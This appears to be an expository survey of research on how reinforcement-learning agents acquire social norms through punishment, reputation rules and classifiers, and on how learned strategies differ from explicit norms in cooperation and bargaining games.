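- **Important rule.** An agent that eats a pink berry becomes marked. It changes colour in the eyes of the other agents, but not in its own. Whoever hits a marked agent receives 35 points, and the mark disappears.
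- **Important rule and silly rule.** Agents also become marked for eating one other kind of berry, which is harmless. Köster and colleagues call a rule silly if it has no material benefit of its own.

| Target of the beam | Punisher | Target | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |

Even hitting a marked agent lowers the pair's combined score by 20 points, so a taboo benefits the group only if it prevents enough poisoning to make up for the points lost in enforcing it.

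The agents learned to avoid the poison only when there was a taboo, and they acquired the necessary skills in a regular order. They soon stopped firing at unmarked agents, a mistake that lost them 20 points each time. They then got better at hitting marked agents, so successful punishments became more frequent. They began to eat fewer taboo berries only after that, and punishments declined again as offenders became rarer.

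Agents learn to obey a taboo last because breaking it carries no penalty until other agents punish it. Eating a forbidden berry earns 4 points at once, but the eater loses 35 if another agent hits it. Leaving the poison aside, eating the berry still brings a net gain on average as long as fewer than about 11 per cent of offences (4/35) lead to a hit. A prompt hit is also easier to learn from, because the agent has eaten fewer other berries that could seem to have caused it.

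Among the 15 populations with only the important rule, those that punished more in the first 200 million steps spent less time poisoned in the next 200 million (r = −0.79). With the silly rule added, the correlation was weaker (r = −0.50, p = 0.057). These correlations don't prove that agents learned to comply from being punished, because a population that learns quickly might start punishing and avoiding poison early without one causing the other. Comparing the sets of rules gives better evidence, because the researchers changed nothing else.

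### What the silly rule added

At first, agents with two taboos broke the rules more often and punished more than agents with one. Later they ate fewer forbidden berries, even though twice as many kinds were forbidden, and spent less time poisoned. Köster and colleagues argue that enforcing any taboo is the same task, chasing and hitting an offender, whereas complying with one requires an agent to recognize a particular berry. A silly rule gives agents more offenders to practise punishing, and better enforcement then makes both taboos easier to learn.

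The gain in total reward did not last. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods. After correction for multiple comparisons, the silly rule significantly raised the group's reward only in the third and fourth. They suggest that the burden of maintaining a useless rule may have cancelled its benefit later on.

The researchers also tested agents one at a time. They took an agent from some point in training, stopped its learning and put it in an otherwise empty room with a single berry or a single marked agent. Agents trained with a taboo were slow to approach the forbidden berry, even the harmless one, although nobody in the room could punish them. A simpler explanation than acceptance of the rule, which might account for the same behavior in a person, is that losses had followed the berry and the agents had not learned that those losses depended on who was nearby. The agents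 also could not tell which of the two taboos protected them from poison, unless they had worked out the delayed effect for themselves.

Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show a norm emerging. The agents learned to enforce and obey a classification that the researchers had made. The researchers chose which berries were taboo, built the marks into the game and rewarded the punishers. They compare this arrangement to medieval Iceland, where a "law speaker" declared which acts were unlawful and anyone could then take an outlaw's property.

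### A norm that nobody wrote

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) left the classification to the agents. In their method, the Classifier Norm Model, an agent has an opportunity to punish whenever another agent is within range of its beam. Firing counts as disapproval, and not firing counts as approval. Every agent receives a record of all these opportunities, including those it did not witness, with the image the potential punisher saw and whether it fired. The researchers compare the record to gossip, or to a database in which cars log who honked at whom.

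Each agent uses the record to train its own classifier, a neural network Ψ that takes one picture c and estimates the probability that the group would punish. Training minimises

L = −(1/M) · Σ [ z · log Ψ(c) + (1 − z) · log(1 − Ψ(c)) ]

where M is the number of opportunities and z is 1 if the agent fired and 0 if it did not. If Ψ(c) is 0.8, for example, the opportunity adds 0.22 to the sum when the agent fired and 1.61 when it held fire. The classifier therefore learns to predict which conduct the group punishes.

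An agent's classifier also determines a bonus, which the training program adds to its reward from the game:

- +α if the agent fires and Ψ(c) is at least 0.5
- −β if the agent fires and Ψ(c) is below 0.5
- 0 if the agent holds fire

Agents get the bonus for punishing as the group does, but they aren't obliged to punish, since an agent that ignores an offender loses nothing.

A small accidental difference in who gets hit can be enough to start a norm. During training, Vinitsky and colleagues sampled 32 punishments and 1,024 unused opportunities at a time and gave the two samples equal weight. Suppose half of the potential targets are grey and half are red, and agents firing at random happen to hit grey ones 3 per cent of the time and red ones 1 per cent. With equal weighting, an accurate classifier puts the probability of punishment at about 0.60 for grey agents and 0.33 for red ones. Firing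 at grey agents then earns a bonus, even though 97 per cent of the opportunities to hit one passed without a shot, and firing at red ones brings a penalty. The difference therefore grows, which Vinitsky and colleagues call a bandwagon effect.

### Two games with several ways to cooperate

In both games, agents have to do some work that earns no points and also agree on which work to do. Allelopathic Harvest has 16 agents and 384 places where red, green or blue berries grow. Agents can replant a place with another colour, and each colour grows faster the more of it there is. Eight agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, the other eight have the same preference for green, and none prefers blue.

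Berries grow about three times as fast when all the places have the same colour as when the colours are evenly mixed. Even an all-blue field is therefore better than a mixed one. In the time a mixed field produces one berry, worth at most 1.67 points on average, a blue field produces three berries worth 3 points in total. A red or green field produces berries worth about 4.5 points in the same time.

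The other game is a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution. Apples grow best if agents clean one kind and leave the other. Cleaning both equally leaves agents no better off than not cleaning at all.

In both games, an agent takes on the colour of the work it last did and may turn grey after eating, so other agents can recognize free-riders and those doing the wrong work from a single image. The beam freezes its target for 25 steps, and a second hit soon afterwards costs the target 10 points. Agents also have selfish reasons to fire the beam, such as freezing a rival who is after the same berry.

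Vinitsky and colleagues ran 20 groups in Allelopathic Harvest and 10 in the cleaning game, and compared them with ordinary actor-critic learners. With the classifier and bonus, the most common berry colour came to fill more than half the field on average, and agents in the cleaning game concentrated on one kind of pollution. Collective returns rose in both games. These returns include the losses from being hit but exclude the bonus for punishing, so the bonus did not directly inflate them.

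The improvement must have come from how the agents used the beam, not from firing it less, because the total number of hits was about the same in Allelopathic Harvest and higher in the cleaning game. In Allelopathic Harvest, free-riders and agents that planted a minority colour became more likely to be hit than those that planted the dominant one, which gave them a reason to plant that colour too.

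Results varied widely between groups, and some settled on blue. If agents happen to plant blue berries early in training and punish free-riders, their classifiers learn to classify planting blue as approved. An agent that then switches to its favourite colour risks punishment. If the whole group switched to red or green, the eight agents that prefer the new colour would benefit and the other eight would be no worse off, but no agent can start the switch safely or propose it to the others.

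### When the classifier keeps learning

Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the classifiers after 50 to 100 million steps. When they let them continue in the cleaning game, collective return rose sharply at first and then fell again. They offer two possible explanations but could not establish which is right:

- Agents that explore sometimes hit cleaners by accident. If these accidents continue after free-riding has declined, the classifiers may learn that the group disapproves of cleaning.
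- A successful norm removes its own training data. Once hardly anyone free-rides, the record contains few cases of punished free-riding, so the classifiers forget to disapprove of it and it returns.

Freezing the classifiers prevents both problems, but the designers have to decide when to do it. They waited until the classifiers' accuracy, averaged over punished and unpunished cases, reached 90 per cent. A frozen classifier also can't adapt if the group later needs a different norm. In the blue groups, freezing preserves a preference that arose by accident early in training.

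Two other changes lowered collective return by less. When each agent learned only from punishments it had seen itself, the return was lower than with the public record but still higher than for ordinary learners. Setting both the bonus and the penalty to 0.9, instead of 1 and 2, reduced the return slightly.

### Who pays the punisher?

Both experiments reward agents for punishing the right targets, with 15 points in the taboo game and a bonus in the Classifier Norm Model. Without such a reward, enforcement can itself become a public goods game. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) examined this problem in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, using groups of five deep Q-learners that played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

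After each round, agents could punish. The punisher lost 10 and the target lost 3. If the target was a defector, which the researchers call "just punishment", the punisher got back 7 in one version, for a net loss of 3, and 12 in the other, for a net gain of 2. In some runs, agents could also choose their partners by reputation, a public score that rose when an agent cooperated or punished justly.

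When just punishment led to a net loss, cooperation failed in every set-up, because the agents did not learn to punish. Dasgupta and Musolesi had expected that a good reputation might repay punishers by attracting better partners, but this was not enough. With a net gain, cooperation emerged in every set-up, and the researchers compared three arrangements over 20 runs each:

| Who could punish | Cooperation at the end | Total reward at the end | Punishment of cooperators |
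|---|---|---|---|
| The partner in the game (direct punishment) | lowest | highest | common early, then nearly gone |
| An agent outside the game (third-party punishment) | higher | lower | never disappeared |
| Both | highest, and reached fastest | lowest | never disappeared |

More cooperation did not mean more reward. Punishing a defector lowers the two agents' combined reward by only 1, because the punisher gains 2 and the target loses 3, but punishing a cooperator lowers it by 13. Even occasional punishment of cooperators can therefore cancel out much of what the group gains from cooperating.

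In the groups with direct punishment, much of the punishment in roughly the first 140 of 2,000 episodes fell on cooperators, which gave agents no reason to cooperate. Widespread defection then gave them plenty of practice in punishing defectors profitably, and cooperation rose quickly around episode 350. Cooperation spread sooner in the groups with third-party punishment. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that these agents may have seen too few defectors to learn precisely whom to punish, which resembles Köster and colleagues' argument that enforcers need offenders to practise on.

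Partner choice helped only when added to profitable punishment. Agents in all arrangements learned to choose cooperators. Partner choice raised cooperation under direct punishment and smoothed out a cycle in which free-riding returned whenever punishment declined, but it slightly delayed cooperation under third-party punishment.

In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) remove the decision to punish from the agent's policy. Each agent has a network that learns which actions by another agent would most reduce its own reward. If the other agent takes one of these actions, a formula sets the fine and also deducts some reward from the punisher. The formula also makes punishment less likely if earlier fines did not reduce defection.

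In a public goods game with five players and a multiplier of 3, a contributor gets back 0.6 of each unit and loses 0.4. Four fines of more than 0.1 each for not contributing outweigh that loss, so contributing becomes the better choice. In simulations, all agents contributed when fines were at least 0.3. When fines were 0.2, all agents contributed only if imposing a fine cost the punisher no more than 0.4.

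Tang and colleagues also tested the method in four grid games, with five runs each. Ordinary learners that had punishment as an extra action often failed to cooperate. The Classifier Norm Model failed in the Coin Game because both agents learned to punish every action for the bonus and stopped collecting coins. When both agents always punish, their classifiers correctly predict punishment, so every punishment earns the bonus. A different bonus size might have avoided this, since Vinitsky and colleagues had chosen the size separately for each of their games.

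When Tang and colleagues removed the network that detects defection from their method, collective reward in the Coin Game fell from 24.6 to almost zero. Reward stayed at 24.6 when they instead removed the part that adjusts how often to punish. The pattern was the same in the other three games. Choosing the right target mattered far more than adjusting how often to punish, at least among agents that had all trained with the same method.

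Punishment can also make human groups poorer while making them more cooperative. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, 2025) reports on 7,100 participants in 360 experimental conditions. Punishment consistently increased contributions, but its effect on payoffs ranged from a 43 per cent gain to a 44 per cent loss.

### How close is this to an explicit norm?

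Agents in the Classifier Norm Model learn something closer to an explicit norm than the learners in earlier sections did. With its threshold of 0.5, the classifier classifies conduct as acceptable or not, as Oldenburg and Tan's norms do. Unlike a tit-for-tat player, these agents apply that judgment to others and enforce it, even when the conduct has not harmed them.

The classifier's verdicts cover much less than a written rule can. Its input is a single picture, so it can only judge conduct that leaves a visible trace, which the two games provide by colouring the agents. It could not apply Oldenburg and Tan's river norm, because that norm has a deadline. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest using short video clips instead, which would help with short deadlines.

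No agent can state the norm either. The norm consists of the weights of a separate network in each agent, so two agents whose networks give different outputs have no shared written rule to consult. An engineer could show a classifier many pictures, notice that it labels grey agents as disapproved, and describe this as a rule against free-riding, but the wording would be the engineer's, and other rules might fit the same outputs. Oldenburg and Tan's agents instead use Bayesian learning to choose among rules already expressed in symbols.

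The classifier also has no standard apart from what the group tends to punish. If agents hit cleaners by mistake often enough, the classifier will label cleaning as disapproved. Under an explicit norm that requires cleaning, those hits would be wrongful, however common they were.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) draws a related distinction between sanctions and the rewards of reinforcement learning. It describes a sanction as symbols in a language that influence everyone who sees or hears about them, because they signal what is normative. In the taboo game, an offender learns to comply because it loses 35 points itself. Agents in the Classifier Norm Model come closer to this account because they learn from punishments that others receive, but they learn a probability attached to a picture rather than anything expressed in language.

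Language-model agents can state a suspected norm, but they are not yet good at learning norms from sanctions. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed such agents as newcomers in simulated communities with arbitrary hidden norms, such as a forbidden exit or an unusual way of queueing. A red cross appeared on any agent that had just broken the norm. The newcomer had 200 steps to pursue its own goals, watch the others and write down what it thought the norm was. The researchers then tested it in new situations without letting it revise what it had written. The best model completed its task without a violation in 55.3 per cent of test episodes. The models sometimes corrected themselves after being sanctioned, but they learned little from seeing other agents comply or be sanctioned.

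## What happens when the norm is a rule for assigning reputations?

A reputation rule can be short enough to write out in full, unlike a norm stored in the weights of a neural network. The rule gives an agent a good or bad standing based on what the agent did and to whom, and others use that standing to decide whether to help the agent. Researchers call this indirect reciprocity, because an agent that helps one partner later gets help from others, whereas direct reciprocity requires the same two partners to meet again.

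### Two rules in one table

In the donation game, a donor either helps a recipient or refuses. The donor's new standing may depend on its current standing, the recipient's standing and the act. Each of these has two possible values, so a complete rule covers eight cases.

| Donor | Recipient | Act | New standing under image scoring | New standing under stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | helps | good | good |
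| good | good | refuses | bad | bad |
| good | bad | helps | good | bad |
| good | bad | refuses | bad | good |
| bad | good | helps | good | good |
| bad | good | refuses | bad | bad |
| bad | bad | helps | good | bad |
| bad | bad | refuses | bad | good |

Stern judging is one of the "leading eight", a family of rules that Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa identified in 2006 as able to maintain cooperation. All eight rules give a donor good standing for helping a good recipient and bad standing for refusing. They also let a good donor keep its good standing after refusing to help a bad recipient. These judgments fill in five of the eight rows, and the eight rules are the eight ways of filling in the other three.

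Suppose agent A has a bad standing because it refused to help a good recipient, and agent B, whose standing is good, refuses to help A. B stays good under stern judging but becomes bad under image scoring, which counts only the act and ignores the recipient's standing. If agent C helps only good recipients, it will then refuse B and lose its good standing too. A single exploiter can therefore start a chain of refusals, even though every agent after A refused only agents with a bad standing.

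Stern judging requires more information to make this distinction. An observer can apply image scoring after seeing one act. To apply stern judging, the observer must also know the recipient's standing at the time, which was set by an earlier judgment of how the recipient treated someone else. Observers therefore need either a shared list of standings or a long record of past encounters.

A reputation rule determines how an agent's acts affect its reputation, while a strategy determines whom the agent helps. For example, an agent using the discriminator strategy helps recipients with good reputations and refuses those with bad ones, and it can do this under either rule in the table. Learning agents may acquire a strategy, a rule or both.

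### Learning whom to help

Geng and colleagues fixed the rule and let the agents learn a strategy. Each agent saw its partner's standing with probability q and treated the partner as good if it could not see it. Under image scoring, the discriminator strategy is stable if

γq > c/b

where γ is the discount factor. Helping a good recipient costs c now. Refusing leads to a bad standing in the next round, when the next partner notices it with probability q and withholds b. Refusing therefore costs γqb in today's terms.

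With b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent that refuses to help saves 1. If partners see standings 90 per cent of the time, it loses 2.43 by refusing, so helping is better. If they see them only 30 per cent of the time, it loses 0.81, so refusing is better. The break-even point is about 37 per cent. If partners always see standings, the condition for helping becomes γ > c/b, the same as for grim trigger in the repeated game.

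Geng and colleagues' result is limited to agents that always refuse bad recipients and learn only how to treat good ones. Under image scoring, helping a bad recipient earns a good standing as reliably as helping a good one, so it is also worth γqb − c. A patient agent that was free to choose would therefore help everyone, which is also why tit-for-tat is unstable among independent learners. Stern judging removes this problem, because a donor that helps a bad recipient loses c and also gets a bad standing.

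In the image-scoring simulation (b = 5, c = 1, q = 0.9, γ = 0.999), 100 agents began by always defecting and learned to discriminate. Geng and colleagues show that when standings are almost always visible, each of the leading eight rules can sustain its matching cooperative strategy if γ > c/b. In further simulations, agents that started out defecting reached each of these eight strategies.

These agents learned whom to help, but the simulation computed the standings. A trained discriminator responds to the label "bad" but has no record of how an agent gets it, much as the agents in the berry game responded to marks that the researchers had built in. If the researchers replaced stern judging with image scoring, the discriminators would keep refusing bad recipients until they learned to stop because they were losing their own standing.

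### When neighbours learn to judge

Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let agents learn the judgments as well. Their method, Learning with Reputation Reward (LR2), gives each agent two neural networks. One decides whether to cooperate, and the other gives each neighbour a score between 0 and 1. An agent's reputation P is a running average of the scores from its neighbours, and it changes the reward that the agent learns from:

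reward = [β + (1 − β)P] × payoff from the game

The simulations placed 400 agents on a grid, where each played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. Mutual cooperation paid 1 and mutual defection 0. Suppose β = 0.6 and a lone defector gets T = 1.3. A defector with a reputation of 0 then learns from a reward of 0.78 when it exploits a cooperator. A cooperator with a reputation of 0.75 learns from a reward of 0.90 when it plays another cooperator, so defecting no longer looks better.

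The scoring network learns from how well the agent does with each neighbour compared with its average across neighbours. The printed formula adds up these differences, which always gives zero, so the program presumably uses them separately. A penalty also applies when an agent's scores differ from other agents' scores for the same neighbour. Cooperation was highest when this penalty had a small weight of 0.2. When the temptation to defect was strongest, giving the penalty as much weight as the rewards produced the worst result.

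In a dilemma with T = 1.3 and a payoff of −0.3 for a lone cooperator, LR2 agents cooperated 98 per cent of the time. Agents without reputations never cooperated, and neither did agents that could see the learned reputations but whose rewards did not depend on them. In a milder dilemma, agents that could only see the reputations cooperated 95 per cent of the time.

Ren and colleagues also replaced the learned scores with fixed rules. They tried image scoring, stern judging, simple standing, which gives a bad standing only for refusing a good recipient, and shunning, which is harsher than stern judging. The table gives the share of cooperation at four levels of temptation, with a payoff of −0.33 for a lone cooperator and β = 0.6 for the learned scores.

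| T | Learned scores | Image scoring | Simple standing | Shunning | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 1.33 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.35 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.37 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that fixed rules generally do worse than LR2. But the learned scores hardly improved on image scoring, and simple standing beat them at the two highest temptations. Lowering β to 0.5 made a much larger difference, raising cooperation under the learned scores to at least 0.92 in every row.

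Stern judging may have failed because the game makes an agent on the grid play the same move towards all four neighbours, so it can't help the good ones and refuse the bad ones. If it has neighbours of both kinds, one of its acts is bad under stern judging whatever it does.

The published scores suggest a rule that depends only on whether an agent cooperated or defected. By the end of training, defectors had average reputations below 0.1, while cooperators averaged around 0.75 even at T = 1.37. This looks like a graded form of image scoring, and the similar cooperation rates support that reading. However, the scoring network can also use the neighbours' reputations, and these averages do not show whether it does. Writing out the full rule would require scores for the same act towards good and bad recipients.

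Agents from separate runs would probably agree that cooperators deserve higher scores, because the reward formula gives a high reputation the same meaning in every run, but they might disagree about how high. Ren and colleagues ran each experiment five times and averaged the results, but did not compare the rules from different runs. The method also works less well when some agents ignore reputations. When 10 per cent of the population learned only from the game's payoffs, cooperation at T = 1.30 fell from 0.82 to 0.35.

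### Reputation without a built-in meaning

Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object to LR2's reward formula because it also magnifies losses. A cooperator with a good reputation loses more when a partner exploits it than one with a bad reputation. Their own method, COOPER, leaves reputation out of the reward. Each agent keeps a private score between −1 and 1 for every other agent and learns three things:

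- how to combine its scores with those its neighbours in a network pass on as gossip
- whether to cooperate, given the scores
- how to change a partner's score after a game, given their last two encounters

When all agents learn together, the only training signals are the rewards from the game and a bonus for exploration. The learning signal for the decision to cooperate passes back into the two scoring parts, so an agent learns to score others in whatever way improves its own choices.

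In most experiments, ten agents played the donation game with b = 0.5 and c = 0.3. On a network with a few well-connected hubs, they cooperated 72.6 per cent of the time. Song and colleagues report more cooperation than with ordinary actor-critic learners, LOLA or Advantage Alignment, and more than with LR2 in a milder game with c = 0.1. In the Coin Game the improvement was moderate. Cooperation did not emerge without the part that learns from encounters, and it dropped noticeably without gossip.

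COOPER agents can also adapt to a rule that others already follow. Song and colleagues placed one among agents that raised a partner's score by 0.25 for cooperating, lowered it by 0.25 for defecting, and cooperated only with partners scoring above 0.5. Without it, these agents would all defect. The COOPER agent learned to cooperate until its score passed their threshold. It then gave them higher scores, which spread through gossip, and they began to cooperate with one another.

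The rule that emerged when all ten agents learned from scratch is much stranger. Song and colleagues describe it for a fully connected network, where an agent cooperates with a partner whose score is above −0.3 and defects if the score is below −0.6. In their worked example, the partner's score falls by 1 when the judging agent cooperates and rises by 1 when the judging agent defects. Two agents that start with scores of 0 both cooperate, which lowers both scores to −1. They then both defect, which returns the scores to 0, and the cycle repeats.

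This rule is easy to write as a table, but the table does not include the partner's conduct. The score records the judging agent's own last action, so it is not a reputation in the sense used in image scoring or stern judging. It cannot distinguish justified refusal from exploitation, or even a helpful partner from an unhelpful one.

Song and colleagues call the resulting policy a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither agent can gain by changing its strategy alone. They check this with an agent that defects once and then returns to the rule. But an agent that always defects earns 0.5 and 0 in turn, because its partner keeps alternating. That averages 0.25 per round, whereas two agents that follow the rule average 0.10. At least as printed, the rule therefore leaves cooperators open to exploitation.

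Agents in the same run do not always share a rule either. In the fully connected network, all ten agents reached the same pattern. In the network with hubs, the hub agents alternated in a similar way, while agents with few links always cooperated except after mutual cooperation, when they cooperated only some of the time.

Agreement between separate runs is even less certain, because the reward does not determine whether a high score means a good or a bad reputation. If every agent reversed the sign of all its scores and also reversed how it responded to them, the group would behave the same and earn the same rewards. An agent moved from one run to another could therefore mistake a good reputation for a bad one. Song and colleagues averaged cooperation over six runs but did not compare the rules learned in each. They found that cooperation depended on the starting scores. It was 72.6 per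 cent when all scores started at 0, 38 per cent when they started at 1, and 56 per cent when they started at −1.

The method also assumes honest gossip. When agents could manipulate the scores they passed on, cooperation fell to 47 per cent. Larger groups also cooperated less, at 39.8 per cent among 30 agents and 33.6 per cent among 60 after the same amount of training. Song and colleagues suspect that gossip takes too long to reach everyone.

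### A learner that chooses the rule

A designer can guarantee a readable rule by making the learner choose from a list of rule tables. In the work-in-progress workshop paper *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability* (Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos, 2026), a central learning agent chooses from the 16 rules that depend only on the act and the recipient's standing, including image scoring and stern judging.

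The agent governs a simulated population of 100 donors and recipients, each of which always helps, always refuses or decides by the recipient's reputation. At every step the agent sees a sample of L encounters, but not the strategies behind them. It then chooses a rule for assigning reputations, the reputations change accordingly, and one member of the population may switch strategy, usually by imitating a more successful one. The agent's reward is the resulting level of cooperation.

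Pires and colleagues trained agents with samples of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 encounters, then tested them from every possible starting mix of strategies. Agents that saw only one encounter did about as well as if they had chosen rules at random. A single refusal could come from an unconditional defector or from a discriminator that had met a bad recipient, and the two call for different responses. Larger samples generally led to more cooperation and to rules better suited to the current mix of strategies.

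Even with large samples, the learning agent achieved less cooperation than a good fixed rule. Larger samples did not help in populations made up mostly of unconditional cooperators and defectors. Both types ignore standings, so changing how members earn them has little immediate effect.

Each rule the agent selects is an explicit table, but its policy for selecting them is a neural network. An observer who knows the current table cannot tell from it which table will apply after the next sample. This matters to a donor facing a bad recipient, because a donor who refuses to help keeps a good reputation under stern judging but loses it under image scoring. Separately trained agents might also choose different rules in the same situation. Pires and colleagues map the rule their trained agents used most often for each mix of strategies, but the map does not show how often the agents disagreed.

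## Where do learned strategies and explicit norms come apart?

Agents that have learned to cooperate and people who follow a norm of cooperation can leave identical records of behavior. Suppose four pairs of players play the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and each pair uses a different strategy (always cooperate, grim trigger, tit-for-tat or win-stay lose-shift). After 1,000 rounds without a mistake, every player has cooperated 1,000 times and earned 2,000, so an observer cannot tell from the record which strategy each pair used.

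Now one player in each pair, the offender, defects by accident against the other, the victim. In the table, the offender's move comes first and the victim's second. The totals cover the four rounds shown. Without the accident, each player would have earned 8.

| Strategy of both players | Accident | Next round | Third round | Fourth round | Offender's total | Victim's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
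| Always cooperate | DC | CC | CC | CC | 9 | 5 |
| Grim trigger | DC | DD | DD | DD | 3 | −1 |
| Tit-for-tat | DC | CD | DC | CD | 4 | 4 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | DC | DD | CC | CC | 7 | 3 |

An observer who had seen only the first 1,000 rounds could have described them with any of these rules:

- **The pacifist rule:** never defect.
- **The fairness rule:** never defect against a partner who cooperated in the previous round.
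- **The retaliation rule:** always defect against a partner who defected in the previous round.

All three rules fit the record perfectly, but they can't all be in force, because after the accident the pacifist rule forbids the victim from defecting and the retaliation rule requires it. The next table shows who breaks each rule in the round after the accident.

| Rule | Always cooperate | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay lose-shift |
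|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacifist | nobody | both | victim | both |
| Fairness | nobody | offender | nobody | offender |
| Retaliation | victim | nobody | nobody | nobody |

The players' moves after the accident show that they are playing tit-for-tat, but not which rule they are following, or whether they are following one at all. The moves comply with both the fairness rule and the retaliation rule, so they do not show whether the victim had a duty to retaliate or only permission to do so.

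Observers of people face the same difficulty. In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her 2006 book on social norms, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri points out that many norms are prohibitions, and when people obey a prohibition there is nothing to see. She gives the example of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who tried to avoid owing or sharing anything. They repaired leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help they would have to repay, and they hunted alone and in secret to avoid anyone entitled to a share. An observer would have seen hardly any reciprocity among them, even though a norm of reciprocity explains why they hid what they were doing.

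### Choosing acts and judging them

Of the sixteen policies available to an agent that remembers one round, only one obeys the pacifist rule in every situation. Four obey the fairness rule, because it allows either action after a partner defects. Four obey the retaliation rule, including the policy of always defecting, because that rule allows defection against a partner who cooperated.

Norms usually leave this kind of freedom, but a set of norms can determine every move as completely as a policy does. For example, the fairness and retaliation rules together permit only tit-for-tat. Norms and policies therefore differ in more than their level of detail.

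Learned strategies and explicit norms differ in whether an agent's occasional defections count as violations. A tit-for-tat learner that explores at a rate of 10 per cent defects in 5 per cent of the rounds in which tit-for-tat would cooperate. These defections are part of its policy, which is a set of probabilities. Under the fairness rule, however, defecting against a partner who has just cooperated is a breach. An agent can break a norm but not its own policy, because the policy describes whatever the agent does.

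*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) defines a norm in a way that distinguishes it from a learned strategy. A norm for two players has three components: policies that comply with it, policies for punishing, and a function for each player that takes the history and returns "true" if somebody has deviated. A player follows a complying policy while the function returns "false" and a punishing policy when it returns "true". A tit-for-tat table can produce the same moves without the player judging whether anyone has deviated.

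### Situations that training left open

A policy also produces a move in situations that the agents' current play never reaches, but training may have done little to determine that move. Two agents that have long cooperated still have estimates for the state after mutual defection, but they last updated those estimates early in training, when both were playing differently. In a neural network, the response to a situation that never arose is a by-product of training on other situations. The designer can find out the response by putting the agent in that situation.

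The fairness rule covers a partner's first defection, even if nobody in the group has ever defected before. But the wording of a norm can also leave cases open. Bicchieri notes that norms apply to types of situation, and that people must decide whether a case belongs to the type. A norm of revenge usually doesn't apply if the death was an accident, and a norm of returning gifts may not cover a bribe. The fairness rule as worded makes no exception for accidental defections, and a group might want one. Its members can notice this gap by reading the rule and agree on how to fill it before anyone defects by accident.

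### Meeting strangers

People who have never met can cooperate by following a norm they both know, but a learned strategy may work only with the partners an agent trained with. This matters less in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has one obvious way to cooperate. Stastny and colleagues studied what they call bargaining problems, which are games with several ways to cooperate. Each game has more than one stable outcome in which neither player can do better without making the other worse off, and the players disagree about which is best.

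In the simplest example, each player chooses B or S, and both get nothing unless their choices match.

| Both play | Player 1 | Player 2 | Sum | Lower payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| S | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| B or S, by a coin toss both can see | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Each row is the best by some reasonable principle. B gives the highest sum of payoffs, S gives the worse-off player the most, and the coin toss gives the highest product of average payoffs, a standard that goes back to the mathematician John Nash. None of these principles favours a player by name. If two developers train their agents on different principles, the agents will clash when they meet, although neither is trying to exploit the other. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. It can occur here even though the game isn't a social dilemma, since nobody gains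 from a mismatch.

The researchers trained agents in four games. Two of them, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, have a single obvious form of cooperation. The other two were a repeated version of the game in the table and a bargaining version of the Coin Game. In the bargaining version, two coins appear at a time. The players must step on one of them together to collect it, which gives the highest combined payoff but benefits one player more. Only the player of the same colour can collect the other coin. The players can make the outcome more equal by letting the disadvantaged player take such a coin from time to time.

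Some agents learned by LOLA, the opponent-shaping method. Others used a form of tit-for-tat for Markov games. The designer gives these agents a welfare function, which scores outcomes for the pair as a whole. Each of them learns one policy that maximises the welfare function and another that punishes, and switches to punishment when its partner deviates. Stastny and colleagues then compared how agents played with their training partners and with agents from other training runs.

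In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, agents that had not trained together typically cooperated. In the two bargaining games, such agents did slightly worse than training partners if they had trained on the same welfare function, and much worse if they had trained on different ones. LOLA agents have no welfare function, but in the repeated B-or-S game different training runs still settled on different outcomes. Agents cooperated well with their training partners but often failed to coordinate with agents from other pairs.

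The paper reports scores for strangers that used the tit-for-tat method in the bargaining Coin Game. A score of 0 means a complete failure to cooperate, and 1 means the best possible outcome under at least one of two welfare functions. One function is the sum of the payoffs, and the other subtracts a penalty for inequality from that sum.

| One agent accepts | Other accepts the sum | Other accepts the sum minus inequality | Other accepts either |
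|---|---|---|---|
| The sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| The sum minus inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The same disagreement scores 0.12 with one assignment of roles and 0.92 with the other. A likely reason is that only the disadvantaged player has a use for the extra coins. If that player cares about inequality, it takes some, and a partner trained on the sum treats this as defection and punishes it. If the disadvantaged player is instead the one trained on the sum, it never takes an extra coin, so its partner has nothing to punish. Stastny and colleagues did observe agents punishing partners that were only following a different impartial standard.

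Norm-adaptive agents, which accept either welfare function, avoid this mistake. Each one first checks whether its partner is following the other function. If so, it picks again at random from the functions it accepts, and it punishes only behavior that fits neither. The worst score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 when the partner of the agent trained on the sum was made norm-adaptive, and to 0.91 when both agents were.

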